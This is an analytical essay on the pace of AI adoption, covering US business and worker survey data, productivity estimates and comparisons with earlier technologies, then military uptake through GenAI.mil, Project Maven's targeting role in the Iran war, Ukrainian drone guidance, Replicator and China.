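The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023. Its survey goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and gets roughly 20,000 replies. The bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. That November, the bureau broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. A firm that used a chatbot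 only to draft job advertisements could now answer yes. The bureau no longer asks about production alone, so it has no newer figure for that use.

Measured by the broader question, AI use has kept rising. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of Census Bureau data, puts it at 24.6% of firms in early October 2026. The bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order, as Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share hardly changed in the next two surveys, at 24.2% and 25.0%.

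Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. By October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Use also varies by industry. In May, the rate was 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Other surveys from late 2025 gave far higher figures than the Census Bureau's. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them. The table adds a second version of the Census figure, taken from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, that weights each firm by its number of employees.

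| Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses of all sizes (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI in any function | 18% |
| The same businesses | The same, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Senior executives (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Firms that use AI, weighted by employees | 78% |
| Workers aged 18 to 64 (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |

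Allen attributes much of the gap between the Census and executive figures to firm size. Over half of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest 0.9% employ 56% of the workforce. But weighting by employees raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%. Allen's other explanations must matter more than he suggests. Census respondents may think that only substantial use counts, and about a tenth say they don't know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. Allen treats 78% as an upper bound on access at work, which seems right.

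For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia, and found that 69% of firms across the four countries used AI. Like the Atlanta figure, this comes from executives, so it doesn't show that European firms are ahead of the 25% in the Census survey.

### How many people use it regularly

The best data on individual use over time come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming run online every quarter. Each of the two main 2024 surveys had just over 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64. The researchers define generative AI, give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They then ask about use outside the job, how many days people used it last week, and for how long.

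| Measure | Start of the current series | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saves | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The first three rows start in the summer of 2024 and the last two around the end of that year. The figures come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and three data series by the survey's authors: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

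The survey became well known for finding that about 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, the figure Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The researchers later changed the order of the questions and revised their 2024 results, so the figure for that quarter is now 44.6%. Comparing the old 40% with the new 62% overstates the growth by about five percentage points.

Surveys of workers also give different results. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees from February 2026, in which 50% used AI at work but only 13% used it daily. The Washington Times (2026) reports a Federal Reserve household survey from October 2025, in which one in four workers used generative AI on the job. The Real-Time Population Survey put the share at 41% a month later. That 16-point gap is larger than the growth the Real-Time survey found over the previous year,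 so growth rates are meaningful only when they compare results from the same survey.

People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than other people, so Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In Pew's survey, 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, so any bias is probably small.

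### How much work people do with AI

Bick and colleagues can only estimate hours of use, because people answer in ranges. For example, someone who works 40 hours over five days might report using AI on more than one day but not every day, for between 15 minutes and an hour each time. That person used AI for between 30 minutes (two days of 15 minutes) and four hours (four days of an hour), or 1.25% to 10% of the week. The researchers calculate both figures for every worker, count non-users as zero, and now publish the midpoint of the two totals. By that method, people used generative AI in 6.3% of American work hours in spring 2026.

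Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the first version of this estimate, 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and adds that it meant a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each productivity figure is 25% of the matching share of hours. The researchers didn't measure that 25% in their survey. Their own summary, the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), takes it from earlier studies of how much AI helps with particular tasks. The calculation in the original paper begins with the words "If we assume", in a passage that VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* quotes, and the researchers chose the median of five randomised studies as the assumed value. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the assumption, which makes the productivity figure look like a finding.

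The 25% is also a gain in output per hour rather than a time saving. A worker who produces 25% more per hour finishes an hour's work in 48 minutes, a saving of 20%.

The researchers have since asked AI users directly how many more hours they would have needed to do last week's work without AI, after reminding them how many hours they worked. In spring 2026, the extra hours came to 2.2% of all work hours. People used AI in 6.3% of work hours, so on average they did in one hour with AI what would have taken about 1 hour and 20 minutes without it, a gain of 34%. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) found almost the same gain, 33%, for late 2024.

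| Calculation | Share of work hours | Gain in each of those hours | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low estimate | 0.5% | 25% (assumed) | 0.125% |
| August 2024, high estimate | 3.5% | 25% (assumed) | 0.875% |
| Spring 2026, old assumption | 6.3% | 25% (assumed) | 1.6% |
| Spring 2026, workers' own estimates | 6.3% | 34% (reported) | 2.2% |

In the current survey series, AI's share of work hours has grown by about half in a year and a half. The share appears to have tripled since August 2024, when the midpoint of the range was 2%, but much of that increase comes from better measurement. The August survey had only a few broad answer categories, and when the researchers added finer ones that November, the range rose to between 1.3% and 5.4%.

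Two more steps turn hours saved into an estimate of the gain for the whole economy. People who use AI earn more than average, so when Bick and colleagues weighted each hour by its wage, the 1.4% saving of late 2024 became 1.9%. Production also needs buildings and machines, so they multiplied this by 0.57, an estimate of labour's share, and got 1.1%. The same steps turn the latest saving into about 1.7%, if the wage gap between AI users and other people is still what it was in 2024. This is the total gain since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, or about half a percentage point a year. That total is already about twice the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cited.

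The gain exists only if people correctly remember how much time they saved and spend it on more work. As Bick and colleagues point out, someone who finishes early without telling the boss may take a longer break, which is good for the worker but adds nothing to output.

### What has changed inside firms

Most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asks about. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same name, call this adoption "widespread but shallow". People who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI at all, which suggests that few employers have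 redesigned jobs around it.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed used AI regularly themselves, but average use among executives was only 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

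The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice whether AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had raised their employment, 2.0% said it had lowered it, and 95.7% saw no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But each firm counts equally in these percentages, regardless of how many jobs it added or cut.

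Young workers may be an exception. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reviews several studies from this year. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged the use of AI, which would be surprising if AI were the cause. Lambert and Schindler found that how easily a job can be done remotely could explain the decline in junior hiring. The Budget Lab at Yale found little connection between an occupation's exposure to AI and its total employment. AI may be preventing some young people from getting their first job, but these studies don't yet show that this is happening across the economy.

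National productivity statistics can't settle the matter either, because a gain of half a percentage point a year is easy to confuse with other changes. The Economist, in an article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, noted that tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from American farming and construction. Output per worker is relatively low in those industries, so their departure raised the national average without making anyone more productive.

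### Comparisons with the PC and the internet

Bick and colleagues modelled their questions on ones the US government had asked about computers since 1984, to compare the two technologies. They measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. About 40% of adults used generative AI after two years. The internet took about five years to reach that level and the PC about twelve. After three and a half years, 62% of adults used generative AI, while the internet took seven years to reach 60%.

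Most of AI's lead over the PC comes from use outside work. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, and in 2024 about 27% used generative AI for theirs. Outside work, the figures were 5% for computers and 34% for AI.

The ranking depends on the starting dates, which the researchers say they chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year, the PC took seven years to reach a quarter of workers instead of three, and AI looks much faster even at work. Counting AI from the language models that preceded ChatGPT would likewise make its spread look slower.

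Price matters too, because a household in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, while anyone today can try a chatbot for free. The spread of AI is still real, but a new user is weaker evidence of heavy use, because someone who bought a computer probably planned to use it a lot, while someone who opened a free account may only have been curious.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if we count hours of use, AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC. A rough calculation suggests they could be right. In late 2024, people used generative AI in at most 5.4% of work hours. In 1984, 25% of workers had computers. If they used them for about an hour and three quarters of an eight-hour day, computers were already in use for the same share of work hours. That is plausible, because secretaries and other office staff were among the heaviest early users. But the government didn't ask in 1984 how long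 people used their computers, so we can't tell from its survey.

Electricity is a third comparison, but the lag of nearly 40 years in Paul David's history runs until factories became visibly more productive, while the two years in the AI comparison run only until 40% of adults had used a chatbot. By the standard used for electricity, AI's lag has not ended yet.

One popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why this proves little. Social networks are of little use until your friends join, Netflix charged a subscription and started with a small catalogue, and Spotify was at first invitation-only. Threads, a social network from Instagram's owner, grew at least as quickly as ChatGPT and then disappointed. The chart also stops after two months, before anyone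 could have reorganised their work, and ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users. These are good objections to the chart, but they don't apply to the survey figures, which are much better evidence that use has spread quickly.

### Programmers and doctors

AI should spread fastest in programming, and data on work hours confirm that programming is ahead. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, another in the series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that people in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI in 9.2% of their work hours in late 2024 and in 15.1% by spring 2026, more than twice the average for all workers. Nearly all the growth came in the two quarters after late 2025, when the share was still only 9.7%.

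Even 15% sounds low for a profession in which AI now writes so much of the code. Part of the reason may be that people were asked how long they spent "actively using" AI. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing a coding agent, then goes to a meeting while it works for three hours, might reasonably answer ten minutes. As agents do more work alone, hours of active use will become a poorer measure of how much AI does.

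Medicine doesn't look slow to adopt AI if we count organisations. In the Census data that Kent Applied compiled, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, three percentage points above the national rate. That lead almost disappeared in the next two surveys. The sector also includes child care, and nursing homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

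Doctors and programmers use AI for different things. Programmers already give AI the central task of their profession, but few doctors in the American Medical Association's survey had asked a chatbot even for a second opinion on a diagnosis. A clinic that uses AI only to transcribe dictated notes counts as an adopter, just like one that lets AI read its scans.

Radiology is the best-known example of a forecast that ignored this difference. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In World Bank slides, Narayanan contrasts this with a projection that the profession will grow for decades. He adds that radiologists don't seem to keep their jobs because they beat AI at any particular skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. This supports his view that better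 models alone don't change a profession. But medicine may not always be slow to adopt AI, because hospitals could reorganise around it once regulators and insurers allowed it.

### Which predictions have held up

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that many more people would use AI than would use it heavily. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly half of American workers use generative AI for their jobs, but American workers as a whole still do about 94% of their work without it. Most firms that have adopted AI use it for only a few things, and most executives see no effect on productivity.

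Their doubts about the speed of adoption have held up less well. Generative AI has gained users faster than the PC or the internet did, and its use at work has kept growing long after people first tried it out of curiosity. They also emphasized how few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models, but by their own account that changed dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. In that case, a product change removed a barrier that had seemed to come from people's slow-changing habits.

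Alexander was right that individuals would not wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Early in 2024 only about 5% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, while that summer more than a quarter of workers said they used it. But these surveys offer little support for his idea that AI would quickly help organisations reorganise around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction, which is about high-stakes work, is still almost untested because none of these surveys measures how serious a mistake would be or whether a person checks the result.

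The surveys also cannot show whether AI will take decades to transform work, because their year and a half of data fits both steady and accelerating growth. The share of work hours in which people use AI has risen by about 1.5 percentage points a year. At that pace, it will take about 30 years to reach half of all hours, but if it instead keeps growing by about a third each year, it will take about seven.

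## How fast armed forces are taking up AI

Most of the public evidence on military AI comes from officials speaking at conferences, reporters with inside sources and a few researchers, rather than from surveys. Nearly all of it concerns the United States and Ukraine. Officials have reason to report fast progress and seldom explain who they count as a user. Still, the evidence shows that adoption varies widely by type of use. American forces got chatbots for office work late, then adopted them quickly. Their targeting software spread only after years of poor results, and most drones still need a pilot.

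### Office work on GenAI.mil

In August 2025, two former Pentagon officials wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the department was still in "experimentation mode", even though it had new contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025). The Pentagon had just moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Radha Iyengar Plumb had led, into its research branch. Plumb and Horowitz feared the move would suggest to the armed forces that AI wasn't ready for everyday use.

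In office work, at least, the slowdown they feared did not happen. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that all the main services have since made it their preferred AI system. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reports that three million people have access.

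That was almost four years after the public got ChatGPT. Security checks explain part of the delay. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon tested the chatbot for months before approving it, and then only for unclassified work. Some staff hadn't waited for approved tools. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) describes how Pentagon employees used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on military computers, which stayed connected to servers in China for several days. Scott Alexander's point about doctors who use AI without their hospital's permission applies to soldiers too.

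The published counts of users don't agree with one another.

| When | Number of people | What the figure is said to count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 80,000 | Staff using any generative AI |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" of GenAI.mil |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | Staff who have used it |
| 22 September 2026 | About 500,000 | Staff who use generative AI nearly every day |
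| 24 September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

The June figure comes from Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, which describes it as daily use. That is almost certainly a mistake, because it would mean that daily use fell by two thirds over the summer. Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gives the same number for all the platform's users. Constantin also dates the 80,000 to the December launch, but James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it was the number using generative AI, mostly models built in-house, when the second Trump administration took office. The rise therefore took about 17 months rather than six.

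The figures for the last two dates in the table also conflict. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports more people in a single week than Mazol said had ever used the platform. Mazol may have been quoting an old number, since his 1.7 million is nearly the same as the July figure in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

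According to Mazol's figures, 57% of the department's staff have used GenAI.mil and about 17% use generative AI nearly every day. Gallup's February poll found that 50% of American employees used AI at work and 13% used it daily. The Pentagon's figures are slightly higher but seven months newer, so the two workforces look roughly level. If two million people do use the platform each week, that is two thirds of the staff, compared with 39% of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs in a given week last spring. On either estimate, the Pentagon caught up with civilian employers within a year of giving its staff a good tool.

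Nobody has published the share of military work hours in which people use AI. Staff had built 100,000 AI agents by April, but that count doesn't show how many are still in use. Stiles and Netessine estimate that generative AI could raise the output of the military and its civil servants by as much as 17%, but this is a forecast rather than a measure of current use.

Reorganisation around AI has barely begun. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is streamlining work in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was still considering how to fit AI agents into its work. He also said it lacked the computing power to put AI into everything, and wanted staff to use smaller models where those would do.

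### Maven, from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in April 2017 as an attempt to use software to search drone video for people and vehicles. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. To win approval, the team paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared whenever a certain object came on screen. By the end of 2017, special operations troops in Somalia had the software.

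Users soon disconnected the Project Maven software. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it labelled far too much. The team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust how the labels appeared. During one raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

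Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, although many of its intended users remained reluctant. Google, which had supplied algorithms, let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir, a data company, then built the Maven Smart System, which shows intelligence from many sources on one screen. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The project still had no settled place in the Pentagon in October 2022, when an official complained that Congress was holding up its transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

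Maven's largest test came in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. By then Maven also contained Claude. In September Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. In March the deputy defence secretary had ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with a regular place in the budget, by the end of September.

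Access to Maven is still widening. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a larger licence took effect on 1 October, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that every Marine command could now have the system. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. A hundred thousand users is only about 3% of the Pentagon's staff, but most staff don't plan operations, so the users may include a large share of those who do.

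Maven has also changed how headquarters work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an official who says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that staff now use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that people were involved at six points in the military's decision cycle. Computers were taking over at three, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A human commander still made the final decision to strike.

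Nine years from the first approval to a program of record is slow for software, though much faster than the decades that electricity took. American forces took up Claude more quickly, and were using it to help choose targets in a major war within three years of Anthropic first releasing it in 2023. By the time Claude was ready, the Pentagon had given thousands of people accounts, connected the data and trained the staff, so adding a new model to that system was closer to a software update than to adopting a new technology. Other armed forces that build similar platforms may also take up later models much faster than the first ones.

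### What 5,000 targets a day leaves out

The most quoted measure of Maven's effect comes from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. As Steckler reports it, American forces could once process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software raised the number to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000 by streamlining the operators' work. The older kind of AI therefore made the larger proportional difference, multiplying the rate by at least ten, while the language model multiplied it by five.

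These rates are for processing targets, and American forces struck far fewer than they could process. Stanley said that they struck 13,000 in the first 38 days of the war, an average of 342 a day. At 5,000 a day they could have processed 190,000. Manson put the number struck in the first 24 hours at 1,000, still only a fifth of the daily capacity. Something other than processing speed must have limited the bombing after that, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. A further fivefold increase in processing speed might hardly have changed the number of strikes.

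The figures also don't measure accuracy. The Pentagon has published no error rate for Maven in Iran, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how the military used the system there. A high rate of targeting doesn't prove that people checked the targets carelessly. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 104 analysts. The US military could easily find that many. But one officer told Manson that he had approved the software's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." To judge how carefully people check targets, outsiders would need to know how long they spend on each one and how many sources they consult.

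Civilian harm is missing too. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US Central Command declined to tell the paper whether AI had played a role. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and had made a targeting mistake. It argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions.

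Later reports blamed people and old data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on unnamed sources. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier but nobody read the note, and that the military's computer systems didn't share information. On this account, better software might have saved the children by bringing the note to someone's attention. Faster software could also do harm if it sends an outdated entry through the process before anyone questions it. The strike shows that a targeting system depends on the accuracy of its records, but it is not good evidence that AI makes more mistakes than people.

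A count of targets also doesn't show whether the war is going well. Steckler compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the United States also dropped enormous numbers of bombs and didn't win. In April, after more than 12,000 strikes, Manson said the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran. This supports Steckler's view that faster targeting has not transformed how America fights, though it doesn't mean Maven failed, since a good targeting system can be used in a poor strategy.

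### Ukraine's drones and their pilots

Adding AI to Ukraine's drones has cost less than adding it to American command posts. Russian jammers often cut a drone's radio link near the target, and the drone then crashes or misses unless software keeps it on course. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300 a drone.

Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. To see what this is worth, suppose that a drone without the module costs $500. (The price is invented, but most of Ukraine's cheap drones cost less than $1,000.)

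| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share that reach the target | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drones launched for each arrival | 5–10 | 1.25–1.4 |
| Price of each drone | $500 | $800 |
| Cost of each arrival | $2,500–$5,000 | $1,000–$1,140 |

The module raises the price of this drone by 60% but cuts the cost of reaching a target by more than half. A pilot who once needed five to ten flights to reach a target now needs one or two, so AI can make pilots several times as productive without replacing them. But a drone that reaches its target doesn't always destroy it, and Steckler notes that the strikes still have low precision.

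All of these systems still need at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. The head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that people overstated the progress of swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other. Even the most basic steps towards autonomy are hard on a small aircraft, because the best image-recognition models that fit on a drone's computer perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions, and a drone has little power to spare for a larger one. Ukrainian units can also connect a drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable, a cheap alternative to AI that jammers cannot block.

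It is unclear how many drones carry AI. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere", but he gave no number. Manson puts Ukraine's output at about four million drones in one year. Fitting each with a $300 AI module would cost $1.2 billion, a large sum for a country at war, and some drones can do their job without one.

Ukraine has changed its institutions more than it has changed its drones. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes volunteers who raise money for equipment within days, developers who update software alongside the troops using it, and a government programme that gets commercial technology into combat within weeks. He doubts that another country could copy the whole system in peacetime, because people accept its risks only when their country's survival is at stake. These changes would help Ukraine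 adopt any cheap technology, but so far they have mainly helped it adopt drones flown remotely by human pilots.

Russia has adapted quickly too. Ruzic reports about 2,800 strikes by Russia's Lancet attack drones up to mid-2024 and a Russian claim that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets. Some Lancets carry smuggled Nvidia computers for automatic targeting. Ruzic writes that Russian software selects targets without meaningful human review, but his example from January 2026 does not show that software chose the target. A reconnaissance drone found a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun and sent its coordinates, and a Lancet then destroyed the gun.

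### Why Replicator delivered hundreds

The United States tried to acquire cheap autonomous systems quickly in peacetime. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, promising "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, the program had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine.

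Stiles and Netessine put Replicator's funding in 2025 at about $500 million, enough on paper for 5,000 Switchblades, so lack of money can't fully explain the shortfall. Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. To avoid setting up a new office, the Pentagon had paid for Replicator out of the services' existing budgets, which left the programme dependent on their bureaucracy. The services insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its warhead.

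The software also caused trouble. Manson learned of an attempt to put Maven's algorithms on Replicator's drones so that they could recognise Chinese ships. The algorithms could identify Chinese destroyers on video, but when the camera was on a small boat, spray on the lens could make them lose track of a ship. Engineers had great difficulty installing the algorithms on the drones, whose manufacturers preferred their own software.

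Command software did much better in a similar period. According to Plumb and Horowitz, a programme to connect the military's operations centres produced a usable system in 18 months and spread around the world six months later. They credit its developers with changing the technology and the way people worked at the same time. Plumb's old office ran the programme, so she is not a neutral judge, but the contrast with Replicator is plausible because a command centre already has power, cooling, network connections and people to correct the software's mistakes.

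Since Replicator's deadline, the Pentagon has replaced the scattered purchasing offices with executives who each control a group of related weapons. In 2026 it also launched a prize contest for drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Replicator's shortfall may therefore be a poor guide to the next programme. But Steckler warns that each executive now has to do work that several specialist teams used to share, and the Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by about 8% in 2025.

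### What outsiders can tell about China

There are no public counts of users, hours or targets for China's armed forces comparable to the American ones. Ruzic, writing in a US Army War College publication, acknowledges that he had to infer China's approach from outside signs because its institutions are opaque. He points to a policy of moving commercial AI into military use, a central authority that sets technical standards for both sectors, and steady government investment in peacetime. These might all speed up adoption, but they don't show how fast it is happening.

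In a March 2026 exercise off the city of Zhuhai, by Ruzic's account, unmanned boats patrolled and intercepted vessels together, sharing decisions. This suggests that China has working prototypes, but it doesn't show how many boats the navy has, how much human operators helped them, or how well they would work if an enemy jammed them. Russia and Ukraine learned such things about their own drones in combat, but China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

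Two articles in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, published in 2023 and 2025, describe some officers' hopes for "dissipative warfare", a plan to wear down an enemy's military, political and economic systems by acting faster than they can respond. Ruzic reads this as a plan to exploit the time Western forces spend on human review. The Pentagon has published equally ambitious plans, but results can fall far short of them, as Replicator's did. Steckler mentions reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, which would be useful against Maven even if China had no equivalent.

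Plumb and Horowitz write of an "accelerating pace of Chinese adoption", but there is little public evidence to confirm or refute this. The reasons they give, such as subsidies, stolen technology and access to advanced chips, concern China's ability to adopt AI. China's progress may well be fast, but one can't tell from the public record whether its forces use AI more or less than American forces do.

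### AI's share of the budget

AI has received a very small share of American defence spending. Stiles and Netessine report that the 2025 budget gave $1.8 billion to programmes directly focused on AI, about 0.2% of the total of more than $849 billion. Adding the $1.5 billion for connecting command systems and the $500 million for Replicator still leaves the share under half a percent.

According to Kraus, the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The total is about 30 times the 2025 figure and would be 11% of a $1 trillion budget. Much of the difference must come from what each figure includes, since a remotely operated drone may contain no AI and a command network needs radios and cables as well as software. Congress still has to approve the money.

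Even a precise figure for AI's share of defence spending would be a poor measure of uptake, because software is so cheap compared with ships and aircraft. Palantir's original Maven contract was worth $480 million over five years, or about $96 million a year. That is about 0.01% of the defence budget, for a system that later helped plan thousands of strikes. (The Pentagon has since raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion.) Replicator received about five times that annual amount in a single year and had far less effect. Budgets also leave out classified spending, including Maven's own budget.

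### Where armed forces are ahead and behind

| Use | Invention | First fielding | Latest known scale | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for US office work | 2017, the design behind today's language models | In-house models by January 2025; GenAI.mil in December 2025 | At least 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 nearly every day | Early, in a few units |
| US targeting software (Maven) | Early 2010s, deep learning for images | Late 2017, in Somalia | Over 100,000 users; 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Substantial in headquarters |
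| AI guidance on Ukrainian drones | Decades ago in missiles; cheap versions are recent | By early 2025 | Many drones, but no reliable share | Large, mostly around piloted drones |
| US cheap autonomous systems (Replicator) | Same methods | By August 2025 | Hundreds delivered by August 2025 | Little |
| Chinese unmanned boats and other military AI | Same methods | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Armed forces are ahead of civilian institutions in using AI for decisions that can kill people. In 2024, few American doctors asked a chatbot even for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Two years later, American forces were using a language model to help choose targets in the Iran campaign, which involved hundreds of strikes a day. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that rapid adoption for consequential tasks, with little human supervision, would count against their thesis that AI is a normal technology. The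 campaign clearly shows rapid adoption for a consequential task, but we can't tell whether there was little supervision without knowing how carefully people checked the targets.

Civilian use of autonomous machines is ahead of military use. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Ukraine's drones still need pilots. Waymo has a slight advantage in this comparison, because its cars keep to roads it has validated, carry bulky sensors and sometimes get instructions from remote staff. But these conditions are also why the technology works first in civilian use.

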